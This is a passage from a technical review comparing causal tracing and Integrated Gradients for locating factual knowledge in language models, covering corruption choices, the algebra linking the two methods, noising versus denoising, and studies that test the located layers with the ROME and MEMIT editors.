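Every value on the map is a comparison with the corrupted run, so the type of corruption matters, as the baseline does for IG. When Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation equal to that of the token vectors, instead of three times as large, it barely damaged the answer and left too little to restore. Uniform noise, and noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors, worked but produced smaller effects. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the strong effect stayed at the last subject token, so it does not appear there merely because the corruption ends there.

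Zhang and Nanda used paired prompts instead of noise. They built 145 pairs of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and used one prompt in each pair as the corrupted version of the other. Noise had produced a clear MLP peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, which was no longer prominent with paired prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with paired prompts.

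Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. They tested this on a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on intact prompts they directed 58% of their attention to "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they directed 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads worked normally and attended mostly to "John", which was now the right answer. Restoring another group of heads, which normally guides the copying heads, recovered the full logit difference between the two names after the replacement, but only about half of it under noise.

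That result makes replacement look more trustworthy, but it does not mean the noise map is wrong. Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. The two kinds of corruption also remove different information. Replacing the subject with "The Colosseum" preserves the information that the sentence is about a famous European landmark, so a restored state only has to supply which one. After heavy noise, it may also have to supply what kind of thing the subject is. This may explain some of the difference between the maps.

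The choice of measure affects even the importance of the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers at this token and divided the result by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. With replaced names, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so under logit difference the middle tokens had more total effect than the last one. They recommend logit difference partly because probability can miss components that make the correct answer less likely. If corruption has already pushed the answer's probability close to zero, restoring such a component can hardly lower it further.

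Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, corrupted the subject by replacing its token vectors with a constant, trained to minimize the gap between the clean answer and the answer after restoration. They did this to reduce what they call spoofing, in which a replacement value causes errors by adding misleading information, as distinct from errors caused by losing information. On held-out prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

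The new map was sharper at the late site. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last prompt token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone, so restoring a window of layers is not always necessary at this site. The higher peak is partly a product of the design, because the training rewarded good recovery. The lower values elsewhere are harder to explain this way and suggest that tracing with noise attributes some effect to layers that do little.

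The results also depend on which tokens the researcher corrupts. In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy names when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with most settings when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". *PRISM Edit* (2026) uses this dependence to study facts that change over time. It traces 500 such facts in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, corrupting the subject's tokens in one experiment and the date's tokens in another, which yields a separate map for each kind of information.

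### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

The results for some individual facts differ from the average. To name the city where "Mitsubishi Electric" has its headquarters, GPT-2 XL relied on the state at "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" had little effect. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows". Both results make sense because the first word already identifies the company. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame". In another case, no part of the name stood out, and the model's prediction that a person played the piano seemed to depend mainly on the word "performing" in the prompt.

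In the last two examples, the model may not have been recalling a fact about the person. A French title makes a French place of death likely, whoever the person is. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, from the dataset Meng and colleagues created. They judged that the model probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of them, such as inferring a nationality from the sound of a name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The two groups may overlap.

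They then built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models to separate these possibilities. For exact recall, they kept correct answers about well-known subjects if the model gave the same answer when they reworded the question and no known shortcut could explain it. For shortcuts, they used invented names, so the model could not have learned anything about the people. For guesses, they used answers of the right type that changed when they reworded the question. A fourth set contained ordinary Wikipedia sentences in which the next word was not a fact.

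Of the four sets of prompts, only exact recall showed a clear MLP peak at the last subject token in the middle layers. Shortcuts showed no decisive location. For guesses and ordinary sentences, the late layers at the last prompt token mattered most. A small classifier could identify the type of prompt from its tracing results 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal numbers, the average result looked much like the 2022 map, even though two-thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern on their own. They do not claim that this explains the original result, but it does show that a minority of prompts can determine the average pattern, perhaps because the model answers more confidently when it recalls a fact.

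These results support the original interpretation in one respect, because the MLP peak appears when the model is most plausibly recalling the fact and disappears when it has no fact to recall. They also mean that a correct answer alone does not justify reading a trace as showing where recall happens. However, the exact-recall set is narrow, since its 1,322 prompts for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts.

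### Other models

Meng and colleagues found the early site in models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the layer where its effect peaked varied. Attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Both sites have also appeared in newer models, including the masked diffusion models that Park and Jo traced.

Qwen models are the main exception so far to the MLP effect in early layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 17 models with 100 facts each. GPT and LLaMA models showed the effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention modules had more effect than restoring MLP modules, and the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

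The test with frozen modules gave a different result. When Choe and colleagues restored a hidden state in the Qwen-based models but kept the early attention modules at their corrupted outputs, the effect barely fell. They concluded that this test does not suppress attention strongly enough. They then set the modules' outputs to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject. This measure again pointed to early attention.

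The two tracing results may not contradict each other. Restoring an attention module's output tests whether that output can recover the answer. Freezing the module tests whether a restored state still depends on the module to recover the answer, which it might not if it already contains the whole name. Early attention normally gathers the parts of a name, so its large effect in Qwen could come from identifying the subject instead of storing facts about it, as Choe and colleagues propose. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in the Qwen model they traced, but it was secondary to the MLP effect, so the relative importance of the two modules in Qwen remains uncertain.

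## When the two quantities coincide and when they differ

Integrated Gradients and causal tracing give exactly the same number for a site if both are applied to the same change in the same run. This follows directly from completeness. In practice, researchers often set up the two methods differently, and then the maps measure different things even if every calculation is exact.

### One site in one run

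Take one site in the corrupted run, such as the hidden state after layer 15 at "le" in the Space Needle prompt. Let $h^*$ be its corrupted value and $h$ its clean value, each a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. Let $G_*(v)$ be the probability of "Seattle" when the model runs on the noised prompt, the researcher sets this one site to $v$, and the model recomputes everything downstream. Setting the site to $h^*$ changes nothing, so $G_*(h^*)$ is the probability in the corrupted run. Setting it to $h$ gives the restoration run of causal tracing. Now apply IG to $G_*$, with $h^*$ as the baseline and $h$ as the input. By completeness,

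$$\sum_{k=1}^{1600} \mathrm{IG}_k = G_*(h) - G_*(h^*) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o] = \mathrm{IE}$$

The IG scores of the site's 1,600 numbers add up to the site's indirect effect, however nonlinear the later layers are. IG only adds how that effect is divided among the numbers. Getting the total from IG also takes more computation than restoring the site, which needs a single run.

The same argument works for other interventions if the surrounding run or the baseline changes:

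| Surrounding run | Path of the site | What its IG scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted value to clean value | Gain from restoring the site (denoising) |
| Clean | Corrupted value to clean value | Loss from corrupting the site (noising) |
| Clean | Zero to clean value | Loss from setting the site to zero (zero ablation) |

The knowledge neuron scores of Dai and colleagues belong in the last row.

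Recent work uses IG to approximate interventions that would take too many runs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of patching each of a very large number of features, which are interpretable directions inside a model. It defines the effect as the change in output when a feature in the clean run takes its value from another prompt, and estimates it from gradients at ten points on the line between the two values. When there is only one prompt, it uses zero as the other value. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the same pair of formulas, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten points and a zero baseline throughout. With enough points and a separate path for each feature, these scores would equal the effects of the interventions they replace.

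IG has a causal meaning even when its score doesn't match the effect of a particular patch. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) rewrites each score in terms of tiny interventions. At every point on the path, one raises a single neuron slightly and measures the change in output per unit of increase. The IG score is the average of these rates, multiplied by the neuron's distance from its baseline. IG and causal tracing both rest on interventions, so contrasting them as correlation against causation is misleading. Their interventions differ in size and in the state of the rest of the network.

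### What breaks the identity

IG and the patch give the same result for a site only if they share a baseline, a surrounding run, a set of moving sites and an output measure, and the researcher adds up the site's IG scores with their signs.

Suppose that a researcher works in the corrupted run but uses a zero baseline. The scores then add up to

$$G_*(h) - G_*(0) = \mathrm{IE} + \big[G_*(h^*) - G_*(0)\big]$$

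The term in brackets is the difference between running the model with the corrupted state and running it with an empty one. A hidden state in a middle layer holds a lot of information that the model needs for any sentence, such as which word it is processing, so this term may be large even though it has nothing to do with recovering "Seattle".

A mismatch in the output measure causes a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A map of IG scores for a logit can therefore differ from a tracing map of changes in probability without contradicting it.

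A single gradient taken in the clean run is uninformative for some measures, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens has moved from the clean one. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero at every site. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer IG to a single gradient, because the rest of IG's path includes points where the gradient is not zero.

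### Why a norm is not an effect

In the 2022 comparison, Meng and colleagues computed IG for individual hidden states with 50 points on each path, and plotted "the norm of the integrated gradient at each state". The norm is the vector's length rather than the signed sum of its entries, so the plotted values do not correspond to the indirect effect.

Write $d = h - h^*$ for the change that restoration makes, and $\bar g$ for the average gradient of $G_*$ along the path. The indirect effect is the sum of the products $\bar g_k d_k$, which is the dot product $\bar g \cdot d$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths:

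$$|\mathrm{IE}| = |\bar g \cdot d| \le \|\bar g\|\,\|d\| \qquad\text{so, if } d \ne 0,\qquad \frac{|\mathrm{IE}|}{\|d\|} \le \|\bar g\|$$

The norm of the average gradient is an upper bound on the size of the effect per unit of distance. The effect reaches that bound when restoration moves the state exactly along the average gradient, or exactly against it. If restoration moves the state at right angles to the gradient, the effect is zero. For example, if a state has two numbers and the average gradient is (3, 4), the norm is 5. A restoring change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and an effect of 5 logits. A change of (0.8, −0.6) also has length 1, but its effect is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A map of norms would show 5 in both cases. It could also show a high value at a token before the subject's name, where the clean and corrupted states are identical and restoration does nothing.

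"Norm of the integrated gradient" could also mean the length of the vector of IG scores, which does include the distance. Calculating this length involves squaring the scores, which removes their signs, so scores of 10 and −10 cancel in the sum but have a norm of about 14. The norm can also make an effect look small. If 1,600 equal scores add up to an effect $E$, their norm is only $E/40$, so a state whose effect is spread evenly over its numbers gets a low value. Either kind of norm could produce a scattered map even when the signed sums form a clear pattern. We can't tell from the algebra alone whether that happened in 2022.

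A norm also cannot show that a hidden state lowers the answer's probability. Meng and colleagues found that in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, restoring hidden states at subject tokens other than the last lowered that probability on average. These states would look helpful on a map of norms.

Dhamdhere and colleagues had already described how a score that leaves out the distance can have the wrong sign. Suppose a hidden unit is $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the average gradient with respect to $y$ is +1. In their image classifier, removing the ten filters with the highest average gradients changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images. When they ranked filters by conductance, which includes the distance, removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the prediction.

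### Two networks that joint IG cannot tell apart

The surrounding run and the set of moving sites matter because sites interact, as two tiny networks show. Each network has two mediators, $a$ and $b$. Both mediators and the output equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

In the network $y = \min(1, a+b)$, either mediator alone is enough to make the output 1. Restoring $a$ in the corrupted run raises $y$ from 0 to 1, but corrupting $a$ in the clean run leaves $y$ at 1 because $b$ is still intact. In the network $y = \max(0, a+b-1)$, the output is 1 only when both mediators are intact. Restoring $a$ alone in the corrupted run therefore leaves $y$ at 0, while corrupting $a$ alone in the clean run lowers $y$ from 1 to 0.

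In joint IG, both mediators move together, so $a = b = \alpha$. The output of the min network is then $\min(1, 2\alpha)$, and its gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The output of the max network is $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$, and its gradient with respect to $a$ is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the gradient averages ½ over the path in both networks.

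| Score of $a$ (the same for $b$) | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | 1 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean point | 0 | 1 |
| Joint IG | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Single-site IG recovers the patching results, as the identity requires. In the min network, moving $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a score of 1 with $b$ fixed at 0, which is the denoising effect, and a score of 0 with $b$ fixed at 1, which is the noising effect. Joint IG gives $a$ a score of 0.5 both when it has a backup and when it cannot work without a partner, although removing $a$ disables the behaviour only in the second case. Joint IG's shares do add up to the total effect of 1, whereas the two denoising effects add up to 2 in the min network and 0 in the max network.

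In these symmetric networks, joint IG also equals the average of the denoising and noising effects. With two mediators, that average is the Shapley value, because they can be restored in only two orders. Without the symmetry, joint IG and the average can differ.

Running several patches at once can unintentionally turn IG computed for each node separately into joint IG. Marks and colleagues point out that nodes can share a computation if none is downstream of another. But if these independent nodes all move in the same pass, each node's gradient also reflects the movement of the others, so the scores are those of joint IG.

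### Sufficiency, necessity and interaction

Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two patterns, described as OR and AND gates, to explain what patching shows. Denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the site is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Neither property implies the other, and a researcher who patches in only one direction will miss parts of some circuits. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate, and noising does the reverse.

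Causal tracing is a denoising method, so a bright site on its map is one where restoring the state is enough to recover the answer, given whatever the corruption left intact. Restoring the state at "le" can bring back "Seattle" because the words "is in downtown" are uncorrupted and still indicate that the answer is a city. The map does not show whether the model would lose the fact if only the state at "le" were damaged. A module at a dark site may still be relevant, since it may be one input of an AND gate, in which case restoring it alone has no effect.

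Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out the exact gap between the two directions. Let $Y$ be the output in the clean run and $Y_*$ the output in the corrupted run. Let $Y_{\text{noise}}$ be the output when one site of the clean run takes its corrupted value, and $Y_{\text{denoise}}$ the output when the same site of the corrupted run takes its clean value. Then

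$$\underbrace{Y - Y_{\text{noise}}}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y_{\text{denoise}} - Y_*}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \underbrace{Y - Y_{\text{denoise}} - Y_{\text{noise}} + Y_*}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction measures how much the site's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is −1 for the min network and +1 for the max network. The term "natural indirect effect" has different meanings in different papers. Pearl originally defined it as the denoising effect, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the noising effect.

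They also proved that the interaction is at most the distance the site moves, times the distance the rest of the model's signal moves, times the greatest curvature of the later layers in the region between the runs. The interaction is zero if the contributions of the site and of everything that bypasses it add. Additivity also makes joint IG agree with patching. If the output is $f(a) + g(b)$, then denoising $a$, noising $a$ and joint IG all give the change in $f$. A single gradient also gives this change if $f$ is a straight line.

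Language models come close to this condition only some of the time. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed both effects and compared the two rankings of heads. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. In the task with John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used new names so that none was repeated. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 on the version with new names. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10 on a task that involves continuing a range of years. These differences matter for the 2022 maps because strong noise on a subject's tokens is a large change, so the interaction could be large, though it need not be. The figures are also for attention heads, not for the MLP modules at the early site.

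Individual heads can rank higher by denoising than by noising, or the reverse. The head with the largest denoising effect in the John and Mary task is one of those that copy the right name. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest noising effect. Nine other heads detect that a name is repeated or pass that information on. All nine were among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads by noising, but only one was among the top 26 by denoising.

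The interaction of a single site shows that the rest of the model matters, but not which part. A negative interaction therefore need not mean that a site backs up a particular component, although it does reflect backup in the min network. Four of the heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups had negative interactions, but three of these had about the same effect whether or not the main copying heads were working, so they were not backing up those heads.

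The difference between the two quantities may not appear in artificial test networks. Researchers sometimes evaluate localisation methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because they know in advance which components carry out the computation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction at any site in 99 of 129 such networks, so two methods that agree on them may well disagree on a trained model.

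### Credit within a layer and along a chain

Now let every hidden state in layer $l$ move together from its corrupted to its clean value. Because the baselines all come from one corrupted run, the scores have the same total at every layer:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \mathrm{IG}^{(l)}_{i,k} = P[o] - P_*[o] = \mathrm{TE} \qquad \text{for every layer } l$$

Here $i$ runs over the tokens and $k$ over the numbers in each state. Joint IG over hidden states can divide credit among tokens but cannot rank layers by total importance.

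The division of credit among tokens changes with depth. Before the first layer, only the subject's tokens differ between the runs, so they receive all the credit. After the last layer, only the state at the final token affects the prediction, so it receives all the credit. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes this effect in BERT, an older language model, fitted with a classifier that reads a special token at the start of the input. IG concentrated on that token in later layers, so the paper reports attributions only for the first layer. At the layers in between, the share at "le" would show how much of the decisive difference remains there. This is useful for following information through the grid, but a high share at layer 15 is not evidence that layer 15 does more of the processing than layer 5.

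Neither IG over module outputs nor a popular shortcut is bound by this constraint. Interpolating each layer's activations requires a separate path for every layer, so some researchers interpolate only the model's input and collect gradients at every layer along that one path. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the two procedures as separate methods. The shortcut multiplies the average gradient at a site by the whole difference between its two activations, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change over that step. In the earlier network with $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x^2$ and output $h_1 h_2$, the shortcut gives $h_1$ a score of 1/3 and $h_2$ a score of 1/2 as $x$ moves from 0 to 1. These scores add up to 5/6, although the output changes by 1.

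Indirect effects behave differently with depth. Suppose that $b$ copies $a$ and the output copies $b$, with clean values of 1 and corrupted values of 0. Restoring $a$ recovers the whole output because the model then recomputes $b$ from it, and restoring $b$ also recovers the whole output. Each has an indirect effect of 1, as would any further copy added to the chain. Adding the effects would count the same information once per link.

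Hidden states at one token in successive layers form such a chain, since each is the previous state plus the new module outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequence with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output recovers "Prize", but restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. The neuron scores highly partly because its clean value already includes the effect of the head's output. Similarly, the effect of restoring a state at layer 15 includes whatever the first 15 layers computed at that position, so the peak on a causal tracing map may not be where the model did the decisive computation.

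Noising effects also overlap when components form a chain. In the John and Mary task, the heads that detect the repeated name feed another group, which steers the copying heads away from it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs with one head from each group, and in every pair, each head had a smaller effect when the other was already corrupted. Adding the effects of whole groups can give a badly wrong total. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone, because the other heads were pushing the model towards the wrong name when the circuit was corrupted.

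### Routing credit along a causal graph

Layer IG assigns the whole effect to every layer, and indirect effects assign it to every link in a chain. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the effect once among causes and their consequences. The method applies to a model's input features when a researcher already knows which features influence which. The paper's main example is gene activity, where some genes encode proteins, called transcription factors, that regulate other genes.

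Ordinary IG moves every feature independently along the path. Causal integrated gradients splits each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain and a remainder. In the basic version, the score of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{d x_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{through features that } i \text{ influences}}$$

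The partial derivative $\partial x_i/\partial\alpha$ covers only the part of a feature's movement that other features don't cause, while $dx_i/d\alpha$ covers all of it. Suppose that a regulator $x_1$ drives a target gene, $x_2 = 2x_1 + r$, where $r$ stands for everything else that affects the target, and that the model's output depends only on the target, so $F = x_2$. If $x_1$ and $r$ both move from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 3. Ordinary IG attributes all 3 to the target, while the causal version attributes 2 to the regulator and 1 to the target. The causal scores still add up to the change in output, unlike Pearl's direct and indirect effects, because the path determines how to divide any interaction.

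The basic version passes credit back one causal step, and an extended version passes it back further. For example, three features might form a chain in which each copies the one before it, and the model uses only the last. The two-step version then attributes the whole effect to the first feature and none to the other two.

On synthetic data with known causes, the causal method ranked the features that start the causal chains almost exactly by their true effects, and took far less time than a Shapley method that uses the same causal information. On real measurements of cells exposed to interferon, it ranked the responsive regulators higher than ordinary IG did. Ordinary IG was better at identifying the genes whose activity had changed most, which is reasonable for a method that credits the features the model uses. The causal method can credit a feature that the model never uses. Michiels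 and colleagues accept this, describing their method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and unsuited to debugging a model's peculiarities.

They did not apply it to hidden states. A transformer's causal graph is known exactly, which seems to make it a natural candidate, but its layers compute each hidden state entirely from earlier ones. If the path follows the values the network actually computes, no site inside the model has a remainder to credit. Passing credit all the way back would give all the credit for "Seattle" to the tokens of "The Space Needle".

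## Direct comparisons on factual recall

Four studies compared gradient scores with causal tracing maps for factual recall. Two used Integrated Gradients (IG), and their scores disagreed with tracing. The other two multiplied a single gradient by the activation, and their results looked much like the tracing map. This is surprising, because IG was designed to fix problems with using a single gradient. But the studies also differ in their models, sites, baselines, output measures and how they reduce thousands of numbers to one, so the split alone doesn't show that averaging gradients along a path makes the results worse.

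### Two comparisons in which IG disagreed

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on five facts they had already causally traced, three about people and two about a company and a brand. In all five traces, the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name were decisive. For the same prompts, they computed IG for hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs, taking the predicted token as the output. They approximated the integral with 50 points using Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places and weights the points so that a smooth curve needs few of them. They then gave each site a single value, the norm described in the previous section. They called the resulting maps "scattered" and did not see the importance of the name's last token or the role of the middle MLP modules in them.

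That conclusion was based on looking at the maps. Meng and colleagues report no correlation and no average over their 1,000 facts. The comparison was fair in that both methods' maps showed single prompts. It was less fair for MLP and attention modules, where tracing restored ten layers at a time and IG scored one layer at a time.

The paper does not state the baseline. The README of its code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, describes a notebook for causal tracing and scripts for editing, but mentions none for IG. Captum, a widely used attribution library, has a function for IG on internal layers whose defaults match the paper's settings of 50 points and Gauss–Legendre quadrature. Its default baseline is an input of zeros, and the baseline for an internal layer is the activation that input produces. For a model that takes token numbers as input, zero means token number 0, which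 in GPT-2 is an exclamation mark. With these defaults, the path for "The Space Needle is in downtown" would start from a run on seven exclamation marks. That run would lack the words "is in downtown" as well as the name, whereas causal tracing damages only the name. The function also moves the states of all tokens in a layer together, which makes it joint IG. However, two matching defaults are weak evidence that Meng and colleagues used this function, let alone that they kept its baseline.

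Chun and Hur (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also used GPT-2 XL, with 500 of the factual statements from the 2022 paper. They scored MLP neurons with Dai and colleagues' method, using a baseline of zero, so each neuron's score is how much the correct answer's probability drops when that neuron alone is set to zero.

Chun and Hur then averaged over the prompts to get a value for each layer's MLP module at each kind of token. IG pointed to layer 1 and causal tracing to layer 17. Chun and Hur do not say how they combined the scores of the 6,400 neurons in each of GPT-2 XL's MLP modules, and a sum, a mean of absolute values and a maximum could each favour a different layer.

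They tested the two locations by editing facts there, using questions from ZsRE, a standard question-answering dataset. ROME, the editor from the 2022 paper, changes the weights of one MLP module, and its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several. In the results below, reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer, and locality is how well it keeps its answers to unrelated questions. Portability is how well it draws consequences from the new fact, and fluency is the quality of the text it generates.

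| Editor and layers | Method that chose them | Reliability | Locality | Portability | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, layer 1 | IG | 65.58 | 56.91 | 27.23 | 493.46 | 43.14 |
| ROME, layer 17 | Causal tracing | 99.88 | 67.83 | 35.04 | 577.19 | 56.29 |
| MEMIT, layers 1–5 | IG | 48.31 | 87.98 | 31.65 | 596.52 | 47.13 |
| MEMIT, layers 13–17 | Causal tracing | 64.35 | 81.89 | 32.12 | 593.56 | 50.95 |

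The overall score is the harmonic mean of reliability, locality and portability. The layers chosen with causal tracing scored higher overall for both editors, and the gap in reliability is large.

Chun and Hur summarise the rest of the table by saying that IG better preserves unrelated knowledge and improves locality and fluency. Their figures support this only for MEMIT, where the advantage in fluency is about half a percent. With ROME, the layer that IG chose did much worse on both measures. Even the MEMIT result can be explained by weak edits, since those in layers 1 to 5 took hold less than half the time and so disturbed little else. The experiment does show that layer 17 is a better place to edit than layer 1 with these two editors, but it leaves most of the other layers untested, and successful editing is a doubtful test of where a fact is located.

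### Two comparisons in which a single gradient agreed

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, presented a software library for attributing the outputs of text-generating models, and used factual recall in GPT-2 XL as a demonstration. They named their method contrastive attribution tracing. It asks which activations make the model prefer the right answer to a particular wrong one, such as Madrid over Paris for "The capital of Second Spanish Republic is". Let $t$ be the right answer, $f$ the wrong one, and $m_{i,k}^{(l)}$ the $k$-th number in the MLP output at token $i$ and layer $l$. Its score is

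$$c_{i,k}^{(l)} = m_{i,k}^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial\big(P[t]-P[f]\big)}{\partial m_{i,k}^{(l)}}$$

The method uses no corrupted run and no integration path. One forward and one backward pass can in principle provide the scores for every layer, although the code in the paper handles the 48 layers one at a time. Sarti and colleagues loaded the model with 8-bit weights, and a small manual check showed little difference from full precision.

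Sarti and colleagues averaged the scores over 1,000 statements, printed the map beneath the one from 2022, and reported that the two "closely match". The match was again judged by eye. The averaged map had its early site at the last subject token, in the middle layers. They acknowledged that their method lacks the causal guarantees of patching and offered it as an approximation that needs less compute.

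The code in the paper leaves out the step that reduces the 1,600 scores of each MLP output to one value. A companion page in the library's documentation, Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, uses the default procedure for this step. In a later version of the source code, that default takes the norm of each token's scores and then rescales the values within each attribution. One comment in the code describes a sum instead, and the defaults may have been different in 2023. But Sarti and colleagues state that they used norms in the paper's other demonstration, on gender in machine translation, so the map that matched causal tracing was quite possibly a map of norms too.

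Park and Jo are the only ones of the four to measure the agreement between maps. Their score for the MLP output at token $i$ and layer $l$ is

$$\alpha_i^{(l)} = \sum_k m_{i,k}^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial \log P[o]}{\partial m_{i,k}^{(l)}}$$

They summed the signed terms, took the absolute value of the sum, and averaged it over facts. Positive and negative terms can therefore cancel within one MLP output but not across facts. They then combined the scores over ten-layer windows, to match the resolution of their causal traces, and computed the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, across the windows at the last subject token. The correlation was 0.90 for LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a masked diffusion model, and 0.98 for Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

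Both analyses started from the same 1,209 facts, but each kept only those that the model answered correctly in that analysis's own clean run, so the final sets differed slightly. Recomputing the correlations on the facts common to all analyses changed them by at most 0.01.

As a third method, Park and Jo set ten consecutive MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in the clean run and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. This knockout is a useful check because it involves neither noise nor gradients, and because it tests necessity instead of sufficiency. Its results correlated with those of causal tracing at 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, so the broad bands of layers that were more sufficient for the answer in these models also tended to be more necessary.

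A high rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, so both curves are smooth and contain few independent points. Suppose that a model has 28 layers, that one score is highest at layer 0 and falls steadily, and that another peaks at layer 4 and falls with distance on either side, with ties going to the earlier layer. The squared differences between the two rankings add up to 100, which gives

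$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 100}{28\,(28^2-1)} \approx 0.97$$

The two scores would peak at different layers and still agree almost perfectly by this measure. The same calculation gives about 0.63 for peaks at layers 0 and 17 in a 48-layer model. So correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 rule out a disagreement as large as the one Chun and Hur found, but they don't establish that the peaks coincide. They also concern only the order of layers at one token. Park and Jo report separately that, across tokens, the gradient scores were strongest at the last subject token.

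They also edited 500 facts with MEMIT, moving a four-layer window through each model and recording how often the edit succeeded. In LLaDA, editing success had a correlation of 0.98 with the tracing scores. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because the tracing scores fell after the early and middle layers while editing kept working across a much wider range of layers. All three localisation methods agreed on Dream, so the disagreement is between localisation and editing. This limits what the evidence from Chun and Hur can show, because a method can match causal tracing almost exactly and still predict poorly where an edit will work.

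### Which differences could explain the conflict

The table below lists the settings of the four studies. Multiplying a single gradient by an activation involves no explicit baseline, but it uses the gradient at one point to estimate the effect of setting the activation to zero, so the table lists its baseline as an implied zero.

| Setting | Meng and colleagues | Chun and Hur | Sarti and colleagues | Park and Jo |
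|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | LLaDA 8B, Dream 7B |
| Sites | Hidden states, MLP and attention outputs | MLP neurons | MLP outputs | MLP outputs |
| Quantity | IG, 50 points | IG, number of points not stated | Gradient × activation | Gradient × activation |
| Baseline | Not stated | Zero | Zero, implied | Zero, implied |
| Output measure | Predicted token, scale not stated | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one | Log-probability of the right answer |
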